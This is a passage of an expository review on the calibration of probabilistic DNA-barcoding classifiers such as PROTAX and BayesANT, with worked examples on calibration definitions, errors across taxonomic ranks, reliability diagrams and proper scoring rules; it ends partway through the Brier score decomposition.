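# Calibration of probabilistic taxonomic classifiers, and what cross-validation can do to secure it

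## Identifying organisms from DNA, and why the answer is uncertain

Taxonomic classification places an organism in the hierarchy of named groups that biologists use. A moth, for example, belongs to the order of moths and butterflies, and within that to a family, a genus and a species. Each level is a rank, and a group at any rank is a taxon. Biologists increasingly classify organisms from DNA, using software. A probabilistic taxonomic classifier takes a DNA sequence (similar classifiers take a photograph or a sound recording) and gives each possible taxon a probability. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the identifications are right, so that about 80% of the identifications given a probability of 80% are correct. Calibration is hard to achieve because identifications from DNA fail for several unrelated reasons.

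### From a trap to a name

DNA barcoding identifies an organism from a short, standard stretch of its DNA. A good barcode differs between species and varies little within them. For animals, the usual choice is a 658-letter region of the mitochondrial gene cytochrome c oxidase I (COI). This region works well for moths and butterflies. *PROTAX-GPU* (Li, Ratnasingham and colleagues, 2024) cites an average difference of 6.8% between species of the same genus and 0.25% within a species. Mycologists use the internal transcribed spacer (ITS), which lies among the genes for the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins. Bacteriologists use the gene for 16S ribosomal RNA, a component of the ribosome.

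To identify an organism from its barcode, someone has to compare the barcode with a reference library, a collection of DNA sequences whose species (or higher taxon) experts have already named. The sequence to be identified is called the query sequence. The main library for animals is the Barcode of Life Data System (BOLD), developed in Canada. UNITE covers fungi, and SILVA covers the ribosomal genes of bacteria and other organisms.

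Suppose a plant-health agency's orchard trap catches a moth. An entomologist could pick the moth out and sequence its DNA barcode alone. But traps often catch far more harmless local insects than pests, and sorting them is slow, expert work. *Prospects and challenges of implementing DNA metabarcoding for high-throughput insect surveillance* (Piper, Batovska and colleagues, 2019) therefore reviews the case for metabarcoding, which sequences the barcodes of a whole mixed sample together.

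A technician extracts DNA from the entire catch. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) then makes many copies of the barcode region, starting from primers, short pieces of DNA that bind at either end of it. A sequencing machine reads the copies into a file, where the moth's reads are mixed with those of every other insect in the trap. Software discards poor reads and chimeras, which are false sequences that form when pieces of two different originals join during copying. It then groups similar reads into clusters called operational taxonomic units, each standing for one presumed species. *Quantifying uncertainty of taxonomic placement in DNA barcoding and metabarcoding*, by Somervuo, Yu and colleagues, describes the last step as finding where each cluster belongs in the taxonomy. Their study used the most common sequence in each cluster as its query. The simplest software finds the reference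 sequence most similar to the query and reports its species.

### Where the name can go wrong

Some species have identical or nearly identical barcodes. The problem is worst in bacteria. Bartoš, Chmel and Swierczková (2024), in *The overlooked evolutionary dynamics of 16S rRNA*, compared 1,240 species within 15 genera and found 176 pairs of distinct species whose 16S genes were more than 99.9% identical. They had begun to doubt 16S after studying a bacterium from a diseased fish. Its 16S sequence pointed quite clearly to a common species, but its whole genome showed that it was a new one, matching the nearest described species at only about 82.5%, where the usual boundary between species is about 95%. SILVA stops at genus because the ribosomal genes cannot resolve species, as Chuvochina, Gerken and colleagues (2025) explain in *SILVA in 2026*.

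COI separates animals better, though hybridisation can carry the mitochondria of one species into another, so that the barcode matches the wrong parent species. It is also common for one species to contain very different barcodes. BOLD sorts animal sequences into clusters that usually correspond to species, using a threshold of about 2.2% difference. Emerson (2025), in *Delimiting Species*, reports that 19% of 459 European moth and butterfly species vary internally by more than that. In two further datasets, which Emerson filtered to keep only widely sampled species, the share was 19% for beetles and 20% for spiders. Variation also grows with the area sampled. Among Mediterranean geometrid moths, 7% of species split into several clusters at a local scale and 17% across the region. A moth from an unsampled valley may therefore have a barcode quite different from every reference for its species.

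The query itself may be short or faulty. Many of the high-throughput machines in Piper and colleagues' review read at most 150 to 300 letters from each end of a fragment, so laboratories often sequence only part of the COI barcode. Fragments of 135 to 250 letters can still distinguish most animal species if they come from the right part of the barcode. Many insects also have old, nonfunctional copies of mitochondrial genes in the cell nucleus. PCR may copy one of these pseudogenes instead of the real barcode and produce a sequence that looks like an extra species. Primers also fit some species better than others. When PCR fails on a single specimen, the technician notices that there is no product, but in a mixed sample the other insects' sequences hide the failure. The classifier might then receive no sequence from the orchard moth, and the moth would be missing from the results.

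Reference sequences can also be mislabelled. An expert may have misidentified the specimen, or a depositor may have entered the wrong name, and every later query that matches the sequence will return the wrong name too. The Canadian centre behind BOLD describes its data releases as validated, with efforts to ensure correctness "at least to the family level", and warns that errors may persist. It is hard to say how common such errors are overall, because names can conflict for several reasons. *Gaps and Data Ambiguities in DNA Reference Libraries*, a study of segmented worms, reports ambiguous records for 25.7% of the species in its BOLD data. In UNITE's *Species Hypotheses statistics* for September 2026, 11,248 fungal clusters have two or more species names. Some of these clusters will contain mislabelled sequences, while others may contain species that ITS cannot separate, or an old and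 a new name for the same fungus.

Most species, however, have no reference sequence. A missing taxon is one with no sequence in the reference library, whether or not scientists have named it. When the DNA comes from a missing species, the nearest-match method still reports the species of the most similar reference, which is always wrong because that reference belongs to another species.

Many of the taxa missing from reference libraries are species that have already been named. Somervuo and colleagues took the insects of Greenland as their best case, with a well-known fauna and a library built for the study region. Their checklist had 1,332 taxa, and the library covered 241 species. For segmented worms, BOLD has barcodes for fewer than 24% of the species on the Arabian checklist and for 30% of those on the Mediterranean one. Worldwide, Emerson counts barcodes in BOLD for more than 376,000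 of the roughly one million described arthropod species. That count may be too high, because *DNA barcode reference library of bush-crickets (Orthoptera, Tettigoniidae) from the Iberian Peninsula* gives only 261,919 species for all animals in April 2025. On either figure, most described arthropod species lack a barcode. Coverage also varies by region, and *Species identification, discovery, and biomonitoring* (Hollingsworth, Fantoni and colleagues, 2026) singles out southern and eastern Europe as badly covered, although they are rich in species found nowhere else.

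The remaining missing taxa have not been named. Emerson cites estimates of more than 10 million arthropod species, ten times the number described. About three quarters of Madagascar's ant species are undocumented, according to Li and colleagues. For fungi, *HFTC*, a paper on classifying ITS sequences, cites an estimate of 12 million species, of which some 150,000 are described. Undescribed species are harder for a classifier to handle than named species that lack a reference. Software can at least use a checklist to find the named species and keep them as candidates, but someone has to estimate how many undescribed species there are and where they belong in the taxonomy.

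The libraries are growing quickly. BOLD's *Dynamic Data Solutions for Advanced Biodiversity Research* lists 20,965,204 public sequences in September 2025 and 23,954,047 on 30 June 2026, a rise of 14% in nine months. SILVA's release of August 2026 holds 15,439,037 sequences of the small ribosomal subunit (16S and its counterpart in organisms with a cell nucleus), but only 905,628 remain in the reference set after curators filter for length and quality and merge near-duplicates. New sequences do not always come with a species name. UNITE's statistics add up to 248,638 fungal clusters at roughly the species level, and about 65% of them have no species name. In the worldwide survey *Global dataset of soil eukaryotic communities*, slightly more than half of the fungal clusters matched nothing in UNITE at 97% similarity.

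A species name alone doesn't show whether it rests on a perfect match in a well-studied genus or on the least bad match in a poorly known one. People who act on the name need to know how likely it is to be right and what the alternatives are. If the agency wrongly identifies the orchard moth as a foreign pest, it may start an unnecessary eradication campaign. The false record can also cause growers to lose an export market, because world trade rules require exporting countries to demonstrate that they are free of particular pests. If the agency mistakes a real pest for a harmless local species, the pest has time to establish itself. In conservation, laws such as the US Endangered Species Act protect formally described species, so a wrong name can extend protection to the wrong population or withhold it from the right one. Monitoring programmes compare lists of species between years, and a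 misidentification in one year's list looks the same as an arrival or a local extinction.

### A probability for every taxon

A probabilistic classifier supplies both. Mathematically it is a function *f* that turns a query sequence *x* into a list of probabilities, one for each of *K* possible taxa at a given rank:

*f*(*x*) = (*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ), with every *p* at least 0 and *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ = 1.

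For the orchard moth, the list might give 0.62 to species A, 0.23 to its close relative B, 0.09 to an unreferenced species of the same genus, and 0.06 to everything outside the genus. The classifier reports species A, with a top probability of 0.62. The probability of a genus is the sum of the probabilities of its species, here 0.62 + 0.23 + 0.09 = 0.94. The species is therefore in doubt, but the genus is fairly safe, and the agency can report the genus.

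The 0.09 for a species without a reference is important even though it is small. The probabilities must sum to one, so a classifier that lists only species from the library has to divide all the probability among them, even when the moth belongs to none of them. PROTAX, a classifier that Somervuo and colleagues published in 2016, includes separate outcomes for named species with references, named species without references, and taxa missing from the taxonomy.

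Dividing each of a set of positive similarity scores by their total gives numbers that sum to one, as probabilities do. But this doesn't ensure that taxa assigned 0.62 are correct 62% of the time. Checking that requires sequences whose true identity is known and a fair way to use them.

### Training, testing and correcting

Suppose the agency has 1,000 moth sequences, each with a species name from an expert. The sequences a classifier learns from are its training data. If the agency trains the classifier on all 1,000 sequences and then tests it on the same 1,000, the classifier will seem more accurate than it is. The result will be nearly worthless, because the training data contain a copy of every test sequence.

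A better plan is to set 200 sequences aside, train on the other 800 and test the classifier on the 200. Those 200 are held-out data, which are labelled sequences kept out of training and used to test or correct the classifier. This test is fair but a little wasteful, because it rests on only 200 predictions, and a different 200 sequences might have given a different result.

*k*-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of the same collection. The agency divides its 1,000 sequences into *k* parts, or folds; with *k* = 5, each fold holds 200. It trains a classifier on folds two to five and uses it to predict the names of the sequences in fold one. It then trains a new classifier on every fold except the second, predicts the second, and continues until it has predicted every fold. The agency can now compare 1,000 predictions with 1,000 expert names, and each prediction comes from a classifier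 that was not trained on that sequence. Usually the agency then trains a final classifier on all 1,000 sequences and uses that one. The cross-validation tested five similar classifiers, each trained on a fifth less data, rather than this final one.

The agency can use the 1,000 predictions either to test the classifier or to correct its probabilities. Suppose 400 of them had a top probability of about 90%, and 300 of those 400 were right. As a test, the agency can report that the classifier's 90% predictions were right 75% of the time. As a correction, it can fit a rule that lowers future probabilities, so that an output of 90% becomes 75%. This is called recalibration. The corrected probabilities will then agree with the 1,000 predictions largely because the rule was fitted to them, so the agency needs labelled sequences that weren't used in the fitting to learn whether the correction works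 on other moths.

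## What it means for taxonomic probabilities to be calibrated

A single identification can neither confirm nor refute a probability. If a classifier gives species A a probability of 0.80 and the orchard moth turns out to be species B, the classifier may still be sound, because it gave other species a combined probability of 0.20. Only many identifications together can show whether the probabilities match the outcomes, and there are several ways to define a match, some much easier to satisfy than others. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where people have compared stated probabilities with outcomes for more than a century.

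### From rain forecasts to species names

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920. The table groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability and shows how often rain followed. Rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so these forecasts were a little too low.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) states the criterion for a long run of forecasts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for every value of ω, it rained on a proportion ω of the days to which the forecaster gave a probability of rain close to ω. This doesn't require a "true" probability of rain for each day. Likewise, the orchard moth either belongs to species A or doesn't, and a probability of 0.62 is a statement about the evidence.

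A Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for everything that might happen and updates them each day by the rules of probability. Dawid's main result is a proof that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. That certainty comes entirely from the forecaster's own probabilities, which may not match the real chances of rain. Oakes (1985) showed how to construct, for any such forecaster, a world in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. In that world, when the forecast is *x*, the real chance of rain is *x* + ½ if *x* is at most ½, and 1 − *x* otherwise. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

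This matters for taxonomy because some leading classifiers, including PROTAX and BayesANT, are Bayesian. Zito, Rigon and Dunson (2022) designed BayesANT to give probability to taxa missing from the reference library (*Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding allowing discovery of new taxa*). If BayesANT's model of how DNA varies were true, its probabilities would be calibrated. Zito and colleagues accept that the model is partly wrong, because DNA is complicated and a fast program needs a simple description of it. Dawid's advice for statistical systems of this kind, such as programs for medical diagnosis, was to use them tentatively and to modify or discard them when their predictions clearly conflict with the facts.

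A laboratory rarely learns the true species behind a sequence from a trap, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed theorems on how such feedback affects expected calibration. A Bayesian who learns every earlier outcome always expects to be calibrated, but without that feedback the expectation holds only under further conditions. A laboratory therefore needs labelled sequences to check whether its classifier is calibrated.

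### Four properties

Let *Y* be the true taxon of a query sequence, *Ŷ* the taxon the classifier reports, *p̂* the highest probability it assigns, and *p*ₖ the probability it assigns to taxon *k*. E[ ] means an average over all the queries of interest, and P( ) means a proportion of them. A vertical bar means "among those for which".

**Mean calibration** requires the average top probability to equal the share of correct identifications:

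E[*p̂*] = P(*Ŷ* = *Y*).

It is a weak requirement, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the agency has 100 identifications in two groups of fifty:

| Top probability | Sequences | Right | Share right | Error in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 too high |
| 0.55 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.15 too low |
| 0.75 on average | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | none |

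The classifier has mean calibration, yet none of its probabilities is right. An agency that acts on every identification above 0.90 would expect two or three mistakes among the first fifty but would make ten. If it also sent the identifications at 0.55 to an entomologist, it would expect 22 or 23 to be wrong, but only 15 would be.

**Calibration of the top probability** rules this out by requiring the match at every value separately:

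P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *p̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*.

The classifier must be right in 95% of the identifications it reports at 0.95, in 55% of those it reports at 0.55, and likewise for every other value of *p*. A classifier with this property also has mean calibration, which follows from averaging over the values of *p*.

The top probability is only one number in the list. For the orchard moth, the list also gave 0.23 to species B. If B is a quarantine pest, the agency needs the 0.23 to be right as well. **Calibration for each taxon** covers it:

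P(*Y* = *k* | *p*ₖ = *p*) = *p*, for every taxon *k* and every *p*.

Of all the moths that the classifier gives a 0.23 probability of belonging to B, 23% must belong to B, whether or not the classifier reported B as their species.

**Calibration of the whole probability vector** (the complete list of probabilities) is the most demanding of the four:

P(*Y* = *k* | *f*(*x*) = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ)) = *p*ₖ, for every taxon *k* and every list.

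The four outcomes must occur in the proportions 0.62, 0.23, 0.09 and 0.06 among all the moths that receive exactly that list, as the orchard moth did. This property implies the other three, because any group of sequences that share one probability is made up of smaller groups that share a whole list. If the probability is right in each smaller group, it is right in the larger one.

People usually present the four as a ladder, but calibration for each taxon doesn't quite fit on it. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample, here with species names added. Forty sequences fall into four groups of ten:

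| Probabilities for A, B, C | True number of A, B, C | Species reported | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 | C | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 | A | 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 | B | 5 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 | B | 7 |

The probabilities for each species are calibrated. For example, species A gets 0.4 in the second and third groups, and 8 of those 20 sequences are A. But the top probability is also 0.4 in the first two groups, where the classifier is right for only 7 of 20 sequences, or 35%. Mean calibration fails as well, since the average top probability is 0.50 and the classifier is right for 19 of 40, or 47.5%. These mismatches arise from choosing the highest probability in each list. A was more common in the third group, where the classifier reported B, than in the second, where it reported A. Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare, and the gap here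 is small.

The PROTAX and BayesANT papers define calibration differently. *Unbiased probabilistic taxonomic classification for DNA barcoding* (Somervuo, Koskela and colleagues, 2015; dated 2016 in later work), which introduced PROTAX, calls a classifier "unbiased" if, for example, outcomes with a probability of 0.9 are correct in 90% of cases. A classifier that was right in 50% or 99% of those cases would be biased. The paper tests this only for the most probable outcome, so in practice "unbiased" means that the top probability is calibrated. Zito and colleagues call BayesANT's probabilities calibrated if the average probability of the predicted taxa equals the accuracy, which is mean calibration. They credit this definition to the PROTAX paper, although the wording there is stricter. A reader could easily take BayesANT's "well calibrated" and PROTAX's "unbiased" for the same claim, but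 the classifier in the two-group example would meet only BayesANT's definition.

A practical reason to settle for less than calibration of the whole probability vector is that testing it can take too many samples. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, without further assumptions, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of classes. The Finnish arthropod library on which Zito and colleagues tested BayesANT has 10,985 species. Even calibration for each taxon cannot be tested there at species level, because 3,025 of those species have only one sequence. The top probability is a single number per query however many species there are, so a few thousand labelled sequences can test its calibration reasonably well.

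### Calibration is not accuracy

Suppose 40% of the moths in the agency's traps belong to species A, 35% to B and 25% to C. A program that ignores the DNA and returns 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for every moth is perfectly calibrated. Its top choice is always A, with probability 0.40, and it is right 40% of the time. It satisfies even the strongest of the four definitions, because it always returns the same list and that list matches the true proportions. But because the list is the same for every moth, it doesn't help distinguish one moth from another. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, and Somervuo and colleagues made it about a version of PROTAX that returned only its prior probabilities, which don't depend on the sequence being classified.

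This program lacks sharpness because its probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. The PROTAX paper calls sharp probabilities "accurate", a word that elsewhere usually refers to the share of correct identifications. The two meanings are related because, in a classifier with mean calibration, the share of correct identifications equals the average top probability by definition, so raising one raises the other.

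Without calibration, sharpness is easy to fake. Consider three classifiers tested on the same 100 moths:

| Classifier | Top probability | Right | Calibrated? | Sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.40 every time | 40 | yes | no |
| Reads the DNA | 0.90 every time | 90 | yes | yes |
| Reads the DNA and exaggerates | 0.99 every time | 90 | no | very |

The last two are equally accurate, so ranking by accuracy alone would not separate them. The agency would notice the difference only when it relied on the 0.99 and found ten mistakes for every one it expected. Recalibration could turn the 0.99 into 0.90 without changing any of the names. It could not improve the base-rate program, which gives every moth the same list of probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues trace the usual advice, to make probabilities as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, to work by DeGroot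 and Fienberg in 1983.

### Which hundred sequences?

Each of the four definitions contains an average or a proportion, so it refers to some population of queries, even when nobody names that population. For example, if we say that about 80 of 100 identifications given a probability of 80% will be right, we haven't specified which 100 sequences we mean.

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 insects a top probability of 0.90 and is right for 900. It is calibrated at 0.90 for these insects. But if 200 of them are beetles, and the classifier is right for 150 of the beetles and 750 of the other insects, its accuracy is 75% for beetles and about 94% for the rest. A beetle specialist who trusts the 0.90 will make two and a half times as many mistakes as expected. The same classifier will also be overconfident for a trap in which half the insects are beetles, with about 84% right at 0.90.

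Dawid illustrates this failure with weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives the overall frequency of rain every day will pass the ordinary test. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, the same forecaster will fail a test restricted to days that come after rain. Dawid proved that a Bayesian must expect to pass on any such selection, which is a far stricter standard than a good overall record. Dawid also warned that recalibration may correct the overall record without correcting the failures on particular selections.

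A classifier can't be expected to be calibrated on every possible subset of its identifications, because one could always select only the wrong ones. Under Dawid's rule, the choice of which days to include may depend on anything known before the forecast's outcome, but not on the outcome itself. The beetles are a fair subset under this rule, since a technician can usually recognise a beetle without knowing its species.

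The same rule applies to BayesANT's published results. Zito and colleagues set aside about 6,900 sequences, a random fifth of the Finnish library, and trained on the rest. At species level, BayesANT was right for 85.2% of the test sequences, with an average top probability of 0.82. For the 884 test sequences whose true taxon had no sequence in the training data, it placed the new taxon correctly only 31.1% of the time, with an average probability of 0.44. For sequences of species seen in training, it was right 93.1% of the time, and the other figures imply an average probability of about 0.88. As in the two-group example, underconfidence on familiar taxa seems to hide overconfidence on missing ones.

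However, these groups are defined by whether a query's true taxon is missing, which nobody knows in advance, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap of this kind. If 60 of 100 identical sequences come from species A and 40 from a missing species, such a classifier gives A a probability of 0.60 every time and reports it. It is then right for all 60 sequences from A and wrong for the other 40. So the gap between 31.1% and 0.44 doesn't prove that BayesANT was miscalibrated on the Finnish test. But the match between 85.2% and 0.82 was found in a sample in which about one sequence in eight came from a missing taxon. In a less well-studied region that share would be higher, and the probabilities might be too high unless someone adjusted the model.

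Classifiers also make assumptions about the population, which can affect the probabilities as much as the DNA does. In their later study of PROTAX, Somervuo and colleagues identified fungi from sawdust collected in a Finnish forest. They first assumed that all 130,795 species in a worldwide taxonomy were equally likely, and PROTAX gave a species-level probability of at least 90% to only 3% of the clusters. They then repeated the analysis, giving each sequence a 90% prior probability of coming from one of the fungi known in Finland, of which they could match 4,718 to the taxonomy. With the same sequences and references, the figure rose to 14%. Each set of probabilities could be calibrated for the population it assumes, a worldwide mixture or a Finnish forest, but the two can't both be calibrated for this sawdust. The Finnish assumption is surely more realistic, but the study could not confirm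 the resulting probabilities on the sawdust because nobody knew the true species.

Pooling can hide failures in simulations too. Somervuo and colleagues tested PROTAX on artificial families of 100 species, generating five independent copies of each test case. In the hardest case, half the reference sequences carried the wrong name, which made two older classifiers, TIPP and RDP, overconfident. Feeding either program's output into PROTAX removed the overconfidence on average over the five copies, but not within individual copies. A laboratory has only one reference library, so the result for a single copy is closer to its situation. A version of PROTAX that used sequence similarities from the search program BLAST was essentially unbiased in every case.

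One remedy is to name the groups that matter and require calibration in each. Computer scientists call this multicalibration, and Futami and colleagues include such subgroups in their tests. For the agency, the groups might be insect orders, regions or lengths of DNA fragment. Each group needs its own labelled sequences, and the groups most likely to cause trouble usually have the fewest.

### Probabilities across ranks

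A taxonomic classifier gives probabilities at several ranks at once, and these must be coherent, meaning that the probability of every taxon equals the sum of the probabilities of the taxa directly below it. A species can then never be more probable than its genus. *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024) describes two classical ways to ensure coherence, though for the unrelated problem of assigning job advertisements to a tree of occupations.

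The bottom-up method in the job-advertisement study estimates probabilities only for the lowest level and sums them to get the probabilities at higher levels. Zito and colleagues do this in BayesANT. The top-down method, which PROTAX uses, estimates a conditional probability at each branching, such as the probability of a genus given that the family is right, and multiplies these down the tree.

Coherence only requires the probabilities to add up across ranks, so coherent probabilities can all be wrong. Coherence also doesn't determine which name to report. Suppose three species of one genus have probabilities of 0.20 each, and the only species of another genus has 0.40. The species with 0.40 is the most probable, but its genus is less probable than the first, which has 0.60. BayesANT chooses the most probable taxon at each rank, starting from the top, so it would report one of the species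 with 0.20. Its top probability, the probability of the species it reports, is therefore not always the highest species probability.

Going down the ranks, probabilities shrink quickly. Suppose the order is certain, the family has a probability of 0.95, the genus has 0.95 given the family, and the species has 0.90 given the genus. The species then has

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81.

Small errors also build up. If the true figures were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.87, the estimate at each step would be only 0.03 too high, but their product would be about 0.74, so the estimated species probability would be almost 0.08 too high.

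Even if every step is calibrated, the product may not be. Take 200 sequences that all have a genus probability of 0.90. For half of them the species probability, given the genus, is 0.80, and for the other half it is 0.50:

| Species probability given the genus | Sequences | Genus right | Species right | Stated product | Share of species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
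| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The genus step is calibrated, because 180 of 200 genera are right. The species step is calibrated too, since among the sequences with the right genus, the species is right for 64 of 80 in the upper row and 50 of 100 in the lower. Yet the resulting species probabilities are too high in the upper row and too low in the lower, because all the genus errors fall on the sequences for which the species step looks easy. A test of the genus step alone misses this because it pools the two rows. This could happen in practice if some genera have few referenced species. Choosing among few candidates is easy, but the query is more likely to belong to another genus that nobody has sequenced.

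In their later study of PROTAX, Somervuo and colleagues found the probabilities essentially unbiased for fungi, insects, mammals and bacteria, but they checked the conditional probabilities at each rank, whereas PROTAX reports the products of these probabilities for a sequence. They tested complete outcomes in the original PROTAX paper, using simulated data and 336 fungal sequences, but with a taxonomy of only two ranks, genus and species. Neither test shows that the products stay calibrated over the six ranks of the large fungal taxonomy.

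A calibrated species probability doesn't guarantee calibrated steps either. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 for the genus and 0.80 for the species within it, but the true figures are 0.80 and 0.90. The product is 0.72 either way, so the species probability is right, but an agency that reports only the genus will be wrong twice as often as it expects. Futami and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between the expected and actual benefit of a decision is exactly the sum of contributions from the branchings of the tree, so a contribution of 0.1 at the top and one of −0.1 further down cancel. They also point out that calibrating each of the lowest classes separately doesn't in general fix the probabilities at the branchings above.

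Summing species probabilities is guaranteed to give calibrated probabilities for genera and families only under the strongest definition, which requires the whole vector of species probabilities to be calibrated. Calibration of the top species probability alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 100 moths all receive the orchard moth's list, which gives 0.62 to species A and 0.94 to its genus. If 62 of them are species A, the top species probability is calibrated. But if 24 of the others come from outside the genus, the genus is right for only 76 of the 100 moths.

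Zito and colleagues published figures for BayesANT that show a milder form of this. In a second, harder test on the Finnish library, they gave every family an equal chance of supplying each test sequence, which brought in many more missing taxa:

| Rank | Share right | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 97.0% | 0.97 |
| Family | 82.6% | 0.87 |
| Subfamily | 80.8% | 0.83 |
| Tribe | 79.7% | 0.80 |
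| Genus | 75.3% | 0.77 |
| Species | 70.6% | 0.70 |

The average probability matches the accuracy almost exactly at species and order level, but is more than four percentage points too high at family level. A user who chose to rely on the family assignment instead of the species assignment would therefore gain accuracy, but would be using the least well calibrated probabilities in the table.

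## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, a laboratory needs labelled test sequences and two numbers for each one: the top probability, and a 1 if the reported taxon is right or a 0 if it is wrong. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that calibration for each taxon takes the same form, except that the first number is the probability of taxon *k* and the second is 1 if the sequence belongs to *k* and 0 otherwise. The same methods therefore work for both properties, if there are enough data. The two-group example, with 50 identifications at 0.95 (40 right) and 50 at 0.55 (35 right), shows how the methods differ.

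### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst sorts the identifications into bins by top probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of correct identifications in each bin against the bin's average top probability. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The example gives one point of each kind, at (0.95, 0.80) and (0.55, 0.70).

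The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of identifications in it:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |share right in bin *b* − average top probability in bin *b*|,

where *n*_b is the number of identifications in bin *b* and *n* is the total. For the example,

ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.55| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15.

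The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so errors in different bins can't cancel, but errors within a bin can. An ECE with a single bin therefore tests only mean calibration. If the analyst put all 100 identifications into one bin, the average probability and the proportion correct would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero.

### The cumulative plot

The PROTAX and BayesANT papers use a plot that needs no bins. Somervuo and colleagues order the identifications from the lowest top probability to the highest and keep two running totals, one of the probabilities and one of the correct identifications. They then plot the second total against the first. In the example, the curve passes through these points:

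| Identifications counted | Sum of probabilities | Number right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| the 50 at 0.55 | 27.5 | 35 |
| all 100 | 75 | 75 |

The end point compares the number of correct identifications implied by the classifier's probabilities with the actual number. It lies on the diagonal whenever the classifier has mean calibration, as here. Somervuo and colleagues explain in the original PROTAX paper that a longer line, ending farther from the origin, means higher top probabilities, so a long line that follows the diagonal is ideal.

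The local slope shows whether the probabilities in one stretch of the curve are right. It equals the number of correct identifications in that stretch divided by the sum of the probabilities for all identifications there. For the first 50 identifications, the slope is 35 / 27.5 ≈ 1.27, and a slope above 1 means underconfidence. For the last 50, it is 40 / 47.5 ≈ 0.84, which means overconfidence.

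The curve's position is easier to misread. Zito and colleagues take a curve below the diagonal as a sign of overconfidence and one above it as a sign of underconfidence. In the example, the curve stays above the diagonal until the end, yet half the probabilities are too high. Its height above the diagonal is the surplus of correct identifications so far. This surplus grows to 7.5 over the first group, and the overconfident second group cancels it. Starting with the highest probabilities instead would have put the curve for the same data below the diagonal.

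Large tests also make local errors hard to see. If the 50 identifications at 0.55 were part of a test with 1,000 sequences, and all the other probabilities were right, they would move the curve by only 7.5 on an axis that runs to several hundred. In *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, Tygert (2020) instead plots the difference between the two running totals. A calibrated classifier gives a roughly flat line, and the slope is the error in the probabilities. With both axes divided by the number of sequences, the line for the example rises with a slope of 0.15 and then falls with a slope of −0.15.

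Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, propose summarising this line by its greatest distance from zero or by its range, from the lowest point to the highest. Both are 0.075 in the example. The range equals the largest total error over any unbroken run of probabilities, so it stays above zero even when the line returns to zero. It can still be small when errors change sign often. If the 100 identifications formed ten groups of ten, with probabilities alternately 0.15 too low and 0.15 too high, the ECE with a bin for each group would still be 0.15, but the range would be only 0.015.

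### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each probability a penalty once the truth is known, so a lower average is better. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)².

In the example, the question is whether the reported taxon is correct. At 0.95, a correct identification costs 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one costs 0.95² = 0.9025. At 0.55, the costs are 0.2025 and 0.3025. The score is therefore

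(40 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025 + 35 × 0.2025 + 15 × 0.3025) / 100 = 0.2075.

Log loss is the other common choice. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For an identification given a probability of 0.95, the penalty is about 0.05 if it is correct and 3.00 if it is wrong. The average penalty for the example is 0.649.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true chance, and only then. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of being right is *q* and the classifier gives *p*, the expected penalty is

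*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, and the true chance were 0.80. A classifier that gave 0.80 would have an expected penalty of 0.32, but one that gave 1.00 would have only 0.20. Tuning a classifier with this rule would make it overconfident.

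Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Take each group of identifications that share a probability *p*_b, and let *s*_b be the share right in that group and *s* the share right overall. Then

Brier score = Σ (*n*_b / *n*)(*p*_b − *s*_b)² − Σ (*n*_b / *n*)(*s*_b − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*).

| Part | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | squared gap between probability and share right | 0.0225 |
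| Resolution (subtracted) | how much the share right differs between groups | 0.0025 |
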